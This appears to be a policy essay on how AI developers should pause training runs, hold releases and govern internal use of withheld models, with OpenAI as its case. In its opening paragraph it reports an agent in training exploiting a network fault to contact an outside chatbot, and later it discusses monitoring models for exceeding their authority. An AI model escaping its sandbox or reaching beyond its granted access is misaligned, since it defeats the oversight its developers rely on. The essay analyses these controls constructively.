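OpenAI may already have had a small case of a default pause not being applied on time. Under the procedures it announced in August 2026, staff must pause a training run unless they establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is a false alarm. On September 20, an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Unless staff had a good reason, such as having first judged the alert harmless, they took about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

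OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to give the order. To shorten that delay, output has to stop by default unless someone clears the alert, just as the current model should stay in place unless someone shows that the candidate meets the criteria.

A developer can check whether its release review has become a formality by tracking holds, objections and overrides. If managers override nine blocks in ten, either the rule is wrong or nobody believes in it, and the developer should change the rule before staff get used to ignoring it. If a year passes without a single hold or objection, the criteria are probably too easy to meet.

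### Users will go to a rival

When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected trailing companies to be tempted to rush out their own models. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, which is why it proposes shared rules.

The objection is weaker for an ordinary update than for a pause in frontier training, because the developer can still sell its current model. Customers who leave for a better model haven't been harmed by the hold. They are worse off only if the rival's model has the same faults as the held update, or worse ones. If enough customers would switch to such a model, the developer should count that in its estimate of the harm from holding. But there will nearly always be a rival, so the existence of one shouldn't decide whether to ship.

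Shared rules would help most with the largest releases. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. But rules about catastrophic risk wouldn't stop a rival from shipping a slightly less honest chatbot, so each developer will still have to decide alone whether to ship a routine update.

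### A withheld model can still do harm inside the company

A company that holds a release can still use the model internally. OpenAI said it would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model to build later versions of GPT-6. Once OpenAI moves a model out of the isolated research environment for staff to use, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

Staff use therefore needs its own decision, separate from release. OpenAI has improved its process by requiring a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use and monitoring everything its frontier models do internally. The blocking criteria for staff use should be at least as strict as those for release about a model exceeding its authority, even if the criteria for tone or user preference are looser.

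Banning internal use would lose useful evidence, such as the failures that OpenAI's staff found in the long-running model. Limited, closely monitored use can provide some of the evidence for the review date, as long as the people who find the model useful aren't the ones who decide whether it is safe.
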